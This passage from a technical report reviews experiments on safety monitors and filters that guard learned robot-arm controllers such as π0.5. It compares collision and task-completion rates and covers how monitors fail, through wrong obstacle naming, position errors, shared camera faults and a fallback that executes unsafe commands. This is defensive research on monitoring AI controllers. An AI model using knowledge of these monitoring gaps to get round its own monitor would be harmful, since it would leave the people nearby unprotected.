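Inspecting the outputs best suits harm that accumulates. The participants suggested watching for unintended consequences, such as more dust or waste than expected. ONR and the Environment Agency add that a separate system could monitor the volume and radioactivity of the waste. In the dust example, a day's 20 cuts should produce 200 milligrams. If the operator weighs the dust every evening and finds 400, the blunt blade has added only 200 milligrams before someone notices, and nobody had to predict that the blade would wear out. More frequent inspection reduces the possible excess but interrupts the work more often. A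 daily check would come too late for a sample that overheats in a minute.

The participants also suggested qualifying the output by checking each finished package, instead of proving that the AI packed it correctly. If a pellet weighs 80 grams and a capsule 30, a package of ten pellets should weigh 800 grams, and one with a capsule in place of a pellet would weigh 750. Weighing the package would reveal the mistake before the package left the box.

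Inspection comes too late for the first capsule the arm cuts open. A radiation reading of the dust could stop the saw before it reaches a second capsule, but only the containment would keep the first capsule's powder away from the technicians.

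## What experiments show about monitored robot arms

In experiments, a monitor usually prevents most of the collisions that a learned controller would cause, but rarely all of them. Most of the monitors tested so far rely on machine learning to find obstacles, even when the rule that checks each motion is fixed.

### A simulated arm beside a worker

The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS ran one of the larger tests in a project for the technology company Hitachi from August 2024 to March 2025. The institute's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a simulated arm that had to move a cube to a target while a simulated worker entered its workspace in various ways. A controller trained by reinforcement learning planned the arm's path.

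The engineers began with a general list of things that can go wrong with AI, worked out which affected this arm, and chose safeguards that operate while the arm is running. The safeguards form an "AI Safety Envelope" around the controller, based on an architecture in TR 5469. They then ran 10,000 scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many completed the task. Each safeguard made the arm safer, and the combination worked better than any one alone, which suggests that they caught different errors. In some scenarios the envelope intervened when the controller would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

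Kreutz, Beck and colleagues, from the same two organisations, also conclude that such safeguards are effective in simulation. But Fraunhofer IKS gives no rates on its project page and doesn't say which safeguards worked without machine learning. Collisions might have fallen from 20% of scenarios to 10%, or from 2% to almost none. With 10,000 scenarios, the engineers could have measured either rate to within about one percentage point.

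Designers can also train a controller to trigger its monitor less often. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this with an arm trained to reach targets near a simulated person who followed recorded movements. Two techniques that help the arm stay out of the space the person could reach cut interventions tenfold, to about 0.25%. One technique didn't reduce performance, and the other reduced it slightly. The researchers also ran the controllers on a real arm. The study compared only protected versions, so it doesn't show how many collisions the protection prevented.

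### Filters around VLAs

Several teams have tested their filters on the same simulated tasks. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced these tasks as a benchmark called SafeLIBERO, along with a safety filter called AEGIS. The benchmark has 16 tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with household objects as obstacles. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target and one with it blocking the arm's path. A full test runs each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

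AEGIS uses a control barrier function to keep the gripper away from one obstacle. The vision-language-action model π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes without AEGIS and 68.9% with it. Task completion also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm stopped knocking obstacles over in front of the objects it had to pick up. On the longest tasks, though, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Checking a motion took only about 0.36 milliseconds.

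These averages combine very different results from individual scenes. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists the results for each scene. Within one group of eight scenes, the arm with AEGIS avoided collisions in 32% to 100% of episodes, depending on the scene. In the scene with the most collisions, the filter raised task completion from 6% to 92%, among its best results by that measure, yet the arm still hit something in 68% of episodes.

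Wilkinson and colleagues also tested their filter for the whole arm and held object on this benchmark. The arm collided in 27.0% of episodes in their own rerun of AEGIS and in 8.8% with their filter. But it finished its task without a collision no more often with their filter (52.1% of episodes) than with AEGIS (54.4%). With the VLA alone, it did so in 18.3%. In tasks with varied target objects, the whole-arm filter reduced completion from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some of these failures occurred because the VLA reached for an object that the filter would not let it touch.

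*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) provides a controlled comparison, which the case for checking more than the gripper had lacked. With the same cameras and control program, protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2% of episodes. The gain is modest, but it can't come from differences in how the filters modelled the obstacles. The broader filter still doesn't cover the elbow or the upper arm.

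Agarwal also moved the obstacles in patterns such as a small circle or a one-way slide of 300 millimetres. Over five such patterns and a stationary case, with 624 episodes of each, the filter reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share in which the arm completed the task without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. AEGIS, which treats the obstacle's position as fixed from the start, had collisions in 35.7% of episodes. In tests on a small real arm, a person moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. It placed its object correctly in 13 episodes without the filter and 11 with it.

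If Agarwal's filter finds no permitted motion, it executes the VLA's original command. This keeps an experiment going but is the opposite of what the fourth premise requires.

### Where the filters get their obstacles

AEGIS is only partly non-AI, because of the way it finds its obstacle:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to cause a collision.
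2. A second neural network finds that object in the image.
3. Depth cameras turn that part of the image into a cloud of points, and a program discards outliers, including the farthest 20% of the points.
4. The program fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points.

Only the last two steps and the barrier function work without AI. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if all four steps are right, and they attribute most of the remaining collisions to errors in these steps. The model may name the wrong object, the network may put it in the wrong place, or the program may discard too many points and make the obstacle too small. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that AEGIS doesn't protect.

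The filter that Wilkinson and colleagues used on a real arm needed learning mainly for the held object and the objects the arm was allowed to touch. It divided the workspace into 1-centimetre cells and used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to mark each cell as free or occupied. It didn't need to identify what was in a cell, so it treated unrecognised objects as obstacles too. AEGIS, by contrast, protects only the object it has named. In simulation, Wilkinson and colleagues replaced the naming step with correct labels, so their results for both filters exclude naming errors.

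Agarwal's filter names and finds the obstacle much as AEGIS does, then follows it with optical flow, a conventional calculation that tracks small patches of the image from frame to frame. To find out where protection is lost, Agarwal replaced the filter's estimates with exact information from the simulator. With an obstacle that slid 300 millimetres, the results were:

| Information available to the filter | Episodes with a collision |
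|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Estimated shape, position fixed at the start | 30.3% |
| Estimated shape, motion from optical flow | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, exact motion | 20.2% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% |

The fixed-position version also received a different description of the obstacle, so its row isn't strictly comparable with those below it. Even so, perfect information would remove only about 4 of the remaining 22 percentage points. Better cameras alone would not make the filter reliable, because its model of the arm's motion is approximate, its rule doesn't include the obstacle's speed, and parts of the arm are unprotected.

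An average collision rate can also hide naming errors. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model chose a plausible but wrong name, so the filter protected the wrong object. The overall collision rate stayed at 22.4%. In a glovebox, such an error could leave the capsule of powder unprotected.

Detecting obstacles more often doesn't necessarily prevent collisions. In Agarwal's system, repeatedly detecting a stationary obstacle raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points because the estimated shape changed from one image to the next. In the trial on the real arm, a single external camera supplied images to both the VLA and the filter, so a camera fault could cause both to fail.

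### Corrections that take a VLA beyond its training

A VLA learns from demonstrations, so it works best in situations like the ones it was shown, and a filter can move the arm into situations that are different. Hu and colleagues saw this when AEGIS lifted the gripper over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training data. The arm avoided the collision, but the VLA then behaved erratically and sometimes never returned to its task.

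Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, measured the effect on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The filter followed the design of AEGIS. Each VLA received 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of one kind: further ordinary ones, ones that took curved or offset paths with nothing in the way, or ones that went around an obstacle. These are the results for π0.5, with 20 runs per task in each row:

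| Extra demonstrations | Filter | Runs without a collision | Sponge task completed | Drawer task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Around obstacles | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

With ordinary training, the filter prevented every collision, but the arm completed almost none of its work. Training on varied paths raised task completion above its level without the filter. The filter interfered less with a second VLA, GR00T N1.5. With the filter on, that model completed 40% of each task after ordinary training, and 75% and 70% of the two tasks after training on varied paths.

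Huang and colleagues explain the improvement with a short inequality. Let *p*₀ describe how often each situation occurs in ordinary demonstrations, *p*ᵥ how often it occurs in varied ones, and *p*ₛ how often the filtered arm meets it. Let *d* be the distance between two such distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. If a fraction β of the training data is varied, then

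*d*(training data, *p*ₛ) ≤ (1 − β) × *d*(*p*₀, *p*ₛ) + β × *d*(*p*ᵥ, *p*ₛ).

(This β is unrelated to the one used for shared errors in the fifth premise.) Here 150 of 200 demonstrations were varied, so β is 0.75. If ordinary demonstrations were at a distance of 1.6 from the situations the filtered arm meets, and varied ones at 0.8, the mixed data would be at a distance of at most 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.0. Varied demonstrations therefore help whenever they resemble those situations more than ordinary ones do. Nobody measured the real distances, so the inequality could explain the result but doesn't prove its cause.

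The result of training on varied paths is the most useful one for a glovebox, because the demonstrators didn't need to know where the obstacles would be. But varied training doesn't replace the filter. Without the filter, the π0.5 trained on varied paths collided in 20% of runs with familiar kinds of obstacle and 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones. The version trained to go around obstacles collided in 35% and 65%.

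A filter that only brakes along the planned path, like the one in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, keeps the arm in familiar positions but can't take it around a fixed post. A filter that steers can, but it may move the arm into unfamiliar positions, where the VLA may propose more motions that the monitor must refuse. More refusals raise *r*, the probability that at least one of them ends badly.

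### Recognising danger and choosing a better motion

A VLA's output is partly random, so the model can propose several different action chunks from the same image. A monitor could therefore respond to a dangerous chunk by picking a safer one. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) tested what a monitor needs to do this, entirely in simulation.

Bolla's filter contains no learned model. Before each decision, it copies the exact state of the simulated world and simulates the VLA's proposed chunk of actions half a second ahead. If the arm would push an object that isn't part of the task more than 5 millimetres, exceed 200 newtons or tilt its load too far, the filter tries 15 other chunks and takes the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries lifting the gripper. Over 200 pairs of longer tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes with π0.5 from 70.5%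 to 94.0%, while task completion fell from 88% to 83%.

A real arm has no exact copy of its surroundings, so Bolla also trained neural networks, called critics, to predict which chunks would cause a violation. Across all situations, the critics scored a dangerous case higher than a safe one 78% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a critic that was not given the proposed chunk also reached 86%, so the critics had evidently learned to recognise dangerous situations rather than dangerous motions. When comparing 16 chunks proposed in the same situation, they were right only 55% to 56% of the time.

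If the gripper is next to a glass, for example, a critic like this can warn of a collision, but it can barely distinguish the proposed motions that would miss the glass from those that would hit it. The warning may be enough for a monitor that only stops the arm, but not for one that selects the next motion. A hand-written rule that ranked proposed motions by the gripper's distance from other objects did no better than the critics.

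Choosing a safe replacement also requires much more accurate object positions than detecting an unsafe proposal. With a median position error of 2.35 millimetres, Bolla's exact simulator still detected unsafe proposals 95% of the time by the same measure. But when a safe replacement existed, the simulator picked one only 61% of the time, down from 100%, compared with 28% for a random choice. In complete runs, an error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70% of the safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Part of the loss occurred because the filter registered some objects as having already moved more than 5 millimetres, so it stopped checking for that violation.

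Agarwal's filter tolerated position errors far better, keeping 92% of its benefit when the obstacle's estimated position was wrong by 25 millimetres. A rough position is enough to keep an arm out of a padded volume, but not to predict whether a finger will nudge a cup by 5 millimetres. A designer with imperfect cameras should therefore prefer wide forbidden volumes where the task allows them.

A simple fallback accounted for most of the benefit in Bolla's tests. When the filter skipped the comparison and tried only the two lifting motions, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the full method on one set of tasks and 3.5 on the other. This fits the battery study, in which retreating was the best response. Selection also fails when none of the 64 chunks is safe, which happened in one set of tasks at 43% of the decisions with an unsafe first proposal. The simulator took 5 to 8 seconds to compare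 the alternatives, while the arm carries out each decision in a quarter of a second.

A learned monitor has done well on a real arm at the easier task of raising an alarm. *WAtcher* (2026) tested a monitor that uses predicted camera images on a UR7e arm, with three kinds of staged hazard. The monitor reduced hazardous runs from 43 of 60 to 6, while a collision check based on depth measurements reduced them to 19. The monitor had extra training on 258 examples checked by people, so its advantage might shrink with unfamiliar hazards.

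### The results side by side

The figures below compare each controller with and without its monitor. "Harm" means a collision or another violation, as each team defined it.

| Study | Arm and controller | How the monitor locates obstacles | Runs per version | Runs with harm, without → with monitor | Tasks completed, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IKS | Simulated arm, reinforcement learning | Not specified | 10,000 | Fewer with every safeguard | Some loss |
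| Hu and colleagues | Simulated Franka, π0.5 | Learned detection and depth | 1,600 | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulated Franka, π0.5 | Correct labels from the simulator | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Simulated Franka, π0.5 | Learned detection, depth and optical flow | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Agarwal | Real SO-101, π0.5 | The same | 16 | 11 → 3 runs | 13 → 11 runs |
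| Huang and colleagues, sponge task | Real Franka, π0.5 | Learned detection and depth | 20 | 20 → 0 runs | 30% → 5%, or 65% with varied paths |
| Bolla, longer tasks | Simulated arm, π0.5 | Exact copy of the simulator | 200 | 29.5% → 6.0% | 88% → 83% |
| *WAtcher* | Real UR7e, its own controller | Learned prediction from images | 60 (200 for tasks) | 43 → 6 runs | 75.5% → 74.0% |

Dividing the rate of harm with the monitor by the rate without it roughly estimates the share of harm the monitor lets through. It is about 38% for Hu and colleagues, 11% for Wilkinson and colleagues, and 42% for Agarwal's simulations. The calculation for the fifth premise assumed a monitor that misses one dangerous motion in 1,000, and all of these simulated filters let through far more. They are research prototypes tested on deliberately difficult tasks, and a monitor with a measured map of a glovebox should do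 better. Thumm and Althoff's program, which had reliable positions, prevented every collision with the moving arm.

The studies report much less about false refusals. *WAtcher*'s monitor raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without an obstacle, or 5%. At that rate, a glovebox that handled 20 samples a day would be interrupted needlessly about once a day. Agarwal's filter altered about a quarter of all motions, but nobody established how many of those changes were unnecessary. With stationary obstacles and no tracking, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the obstacle but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. Some of those runs may have failed because the arm avoided a real collision, so this figure doesn't measure false refusals either. To tell necessary interventions from unnecessary ones, researchers would have to replay each run without the filter and see whether anything went wrong.

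### Few trials and rare accidents

Even a perfect result in a few hundred trials says little about rare accidents. The 3/*n* rule for clean test records comes from finding the rate *p* at which *n* independent trials would have only a 5% chance of passing without harm. For 300 trials:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

An arm that performs 5,000 tasks a year could have about 50 accidents a year at this rate of about 1%. For the 20 clean runs in one cell of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the upper limit on the accident rate is about 14%. Pooling all 240 filtered runs with familiar obstacles lowers the limit to about 1.2%, if the underlying rate was the same across the two tasks, two VLAs and three kinds of training.

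The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one scene often aren't. If all the episodes within each SafeLIBERO scene ended the same way, 1,600 episodes would carry no more information than 32. With 32 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. Agarwal therefore treats the average for each scene as one sample when comparing filters, which leaves 13 samples for most of the moving-obstacle tests. On the real arm, there were 3 touches in 16 episodes, so the true rate could be between about 4% and 46%.

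Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical but introduces errors. Wilkinson and colleagues found that their simulator sometimes recorded contact between objects that were visibly apart, because it uses simplified shapes. When they checked the recorded collisions, they could confirm 89% of those for the unfiltered VLA but only 41% of those with their filter, and they excluded the rest from their results. The moving obstacles in these experiments are also slower than many real ones. Agarwal's move at 50 millimetres a second, about one thirtieth of the walking speed that ISO/TS 15066 assumes, and Park and colleagues deliberately kept theirs slower than the arm.

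Under SafeLIBERO's usual definition, a collision occurs when an obstacle moves more than 1 millimetre, even if the arm never touched it. When Agarwal counted only episodes with recorded contact, the rates fell from 65.6% to 53.9% and from 27.3% to 13.2%. The filter also made collisions milder. In the tests with stationary obstacles, the typical obstacle moved 148 millimetres without the filter and 33 millimetres with it. Whether a collision would injure someone depends on the force, the shape of the tool and the body part hit, and these tests measured none of them. The rates also don't predict how often a working arm would hit something, because the researchers put obstacles in the way on purpose.

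None of these experiments tests the whole design, in which contracts define the sub-movements, an inspectable tree orders them, and an independent non-AI monitor checks every motion. The filter tests put a monitor around a VLA that runs the entire task. They also use competent VLAs, although the risk bound is supposed to hold for any controller.

Engineers could test the bound by replacing the VLA with a program that keeps proposing harmful motions. If the program proposed 50 in each run, 60 runs would give them 3,000 chances to find an error in the monitor. But they would still have to test the VLA under faults such as a fogged lens, because the program would not reproduce cases where the same fault makes both the VLA and the monitor fail.
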